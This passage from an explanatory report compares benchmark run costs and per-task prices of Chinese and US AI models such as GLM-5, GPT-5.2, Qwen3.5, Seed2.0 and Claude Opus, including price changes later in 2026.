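GLM-5 compares better on cost here than on SWE-rebench, mainly because the index requires more output and less rereading of input. Output made up 79% of GPT-5.2's cost, and GPT-5.2's output price is more than four times GLM-5's. GPT-5.2 also ran at xhigh reasoning effort, where it produced more output than GLM-5. GLM-5 is therefore a bargain for long reasoning, but not for agents that reread a large codebase at every step.

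Artificial Analysis didn't count cache discounts in these costs, which could exaggerate the gap. But even if GPT-5.2's input had been free and GLM-5 had been billed at full price, GPT-5.2 would have cost 3.3 times as much as GLM-5. By the same calculation, Claude Opus 4.5 would have cost only 1.3 times as much as GLM-5, so the size of that gap is less certain.

Kimi K2.5 cost about a sixth as much as GPT-5.2 and a quarter as much as Opus 4.5. M2.5 cost one-eighteenth as much as GPT-5.2 but scored nine points lower. In March, another Chinese model, MiniMax M2.7, matched GLM-5's score on the index at a lower cost of $176.

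### Qwen3.5 and Seed2.0

Alibaba's claim that Qwen3.5 matches Gemini 3 Pro at a fraction of the price is harder to test, because Artificial Analysis' launch review doesn't give the cost of the run. It reports that Qwen3.5 used 86 million output tokens, which cost $310 at Alibaba's prices. The costs of the other three Chinese models' runs imply that each used about 170 to 195 million input tokens. If Qwen3.5 used as many, its total cost would be about $420, or 43% of Gemini's.

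On SWE-rebench, however, Qwen3.5 cost nearly twice as much per solved task as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has the same base prices as Gemini 3 Pro. Qwen3.5 used twice as many tokens, and its bill apparently includes little or no cache discount. In January, SWE-rebench charged the full input price for cached tokens on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next because many hosts didn't support caching for that model. It doesn't state whether Qwen3.5 was charged the same way, but $1.18 is far too much for a run with 91% cached tokens and a normal discount. At Alibaba's list price with a 90% discount, the input would have cost about $0.32. Qwen3.5 may therefore be cheaper or more expensive than Gemini for agent work, depending on the host.

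No outside group has measured Seed2.0 Pro's cost. It would have to use about four to six times as many tokens as GPT-5.2 to cost as much, depending on the mix of input and output. Kimi K2.5 used 2.7 times as many reasoning tokens as GPT-5.2 in the tests by Chen and colleagues, and GLM-5 used 2.2 times as many tokens on SWE-rebench. Unless Seed2.0 Pro uses many more tokens than those two models, it should be cheaper than GPT-5.2, though by less than its list price suggests.

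### Prices later in 2026

The price gap between Chinese and US models narrowed among top models and in some cases nearly disappeared. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the average cost of a task in its index at $0.94 for Kimi K3 and $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 cost $0.32 per task, while OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 Luna cost $0.21.

Cost per task still differed widely on some tests. In September, Vals AI measured $0.10 per task for DeepSeek V4 Pro and $1.29 for Claude Opus 5 on SWE-bench Verified, where their scores were less than a point apart. Anthropic later priced Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 for input and $20 for output, 20% below Opus 5, and cut the price of cached input by 60%.
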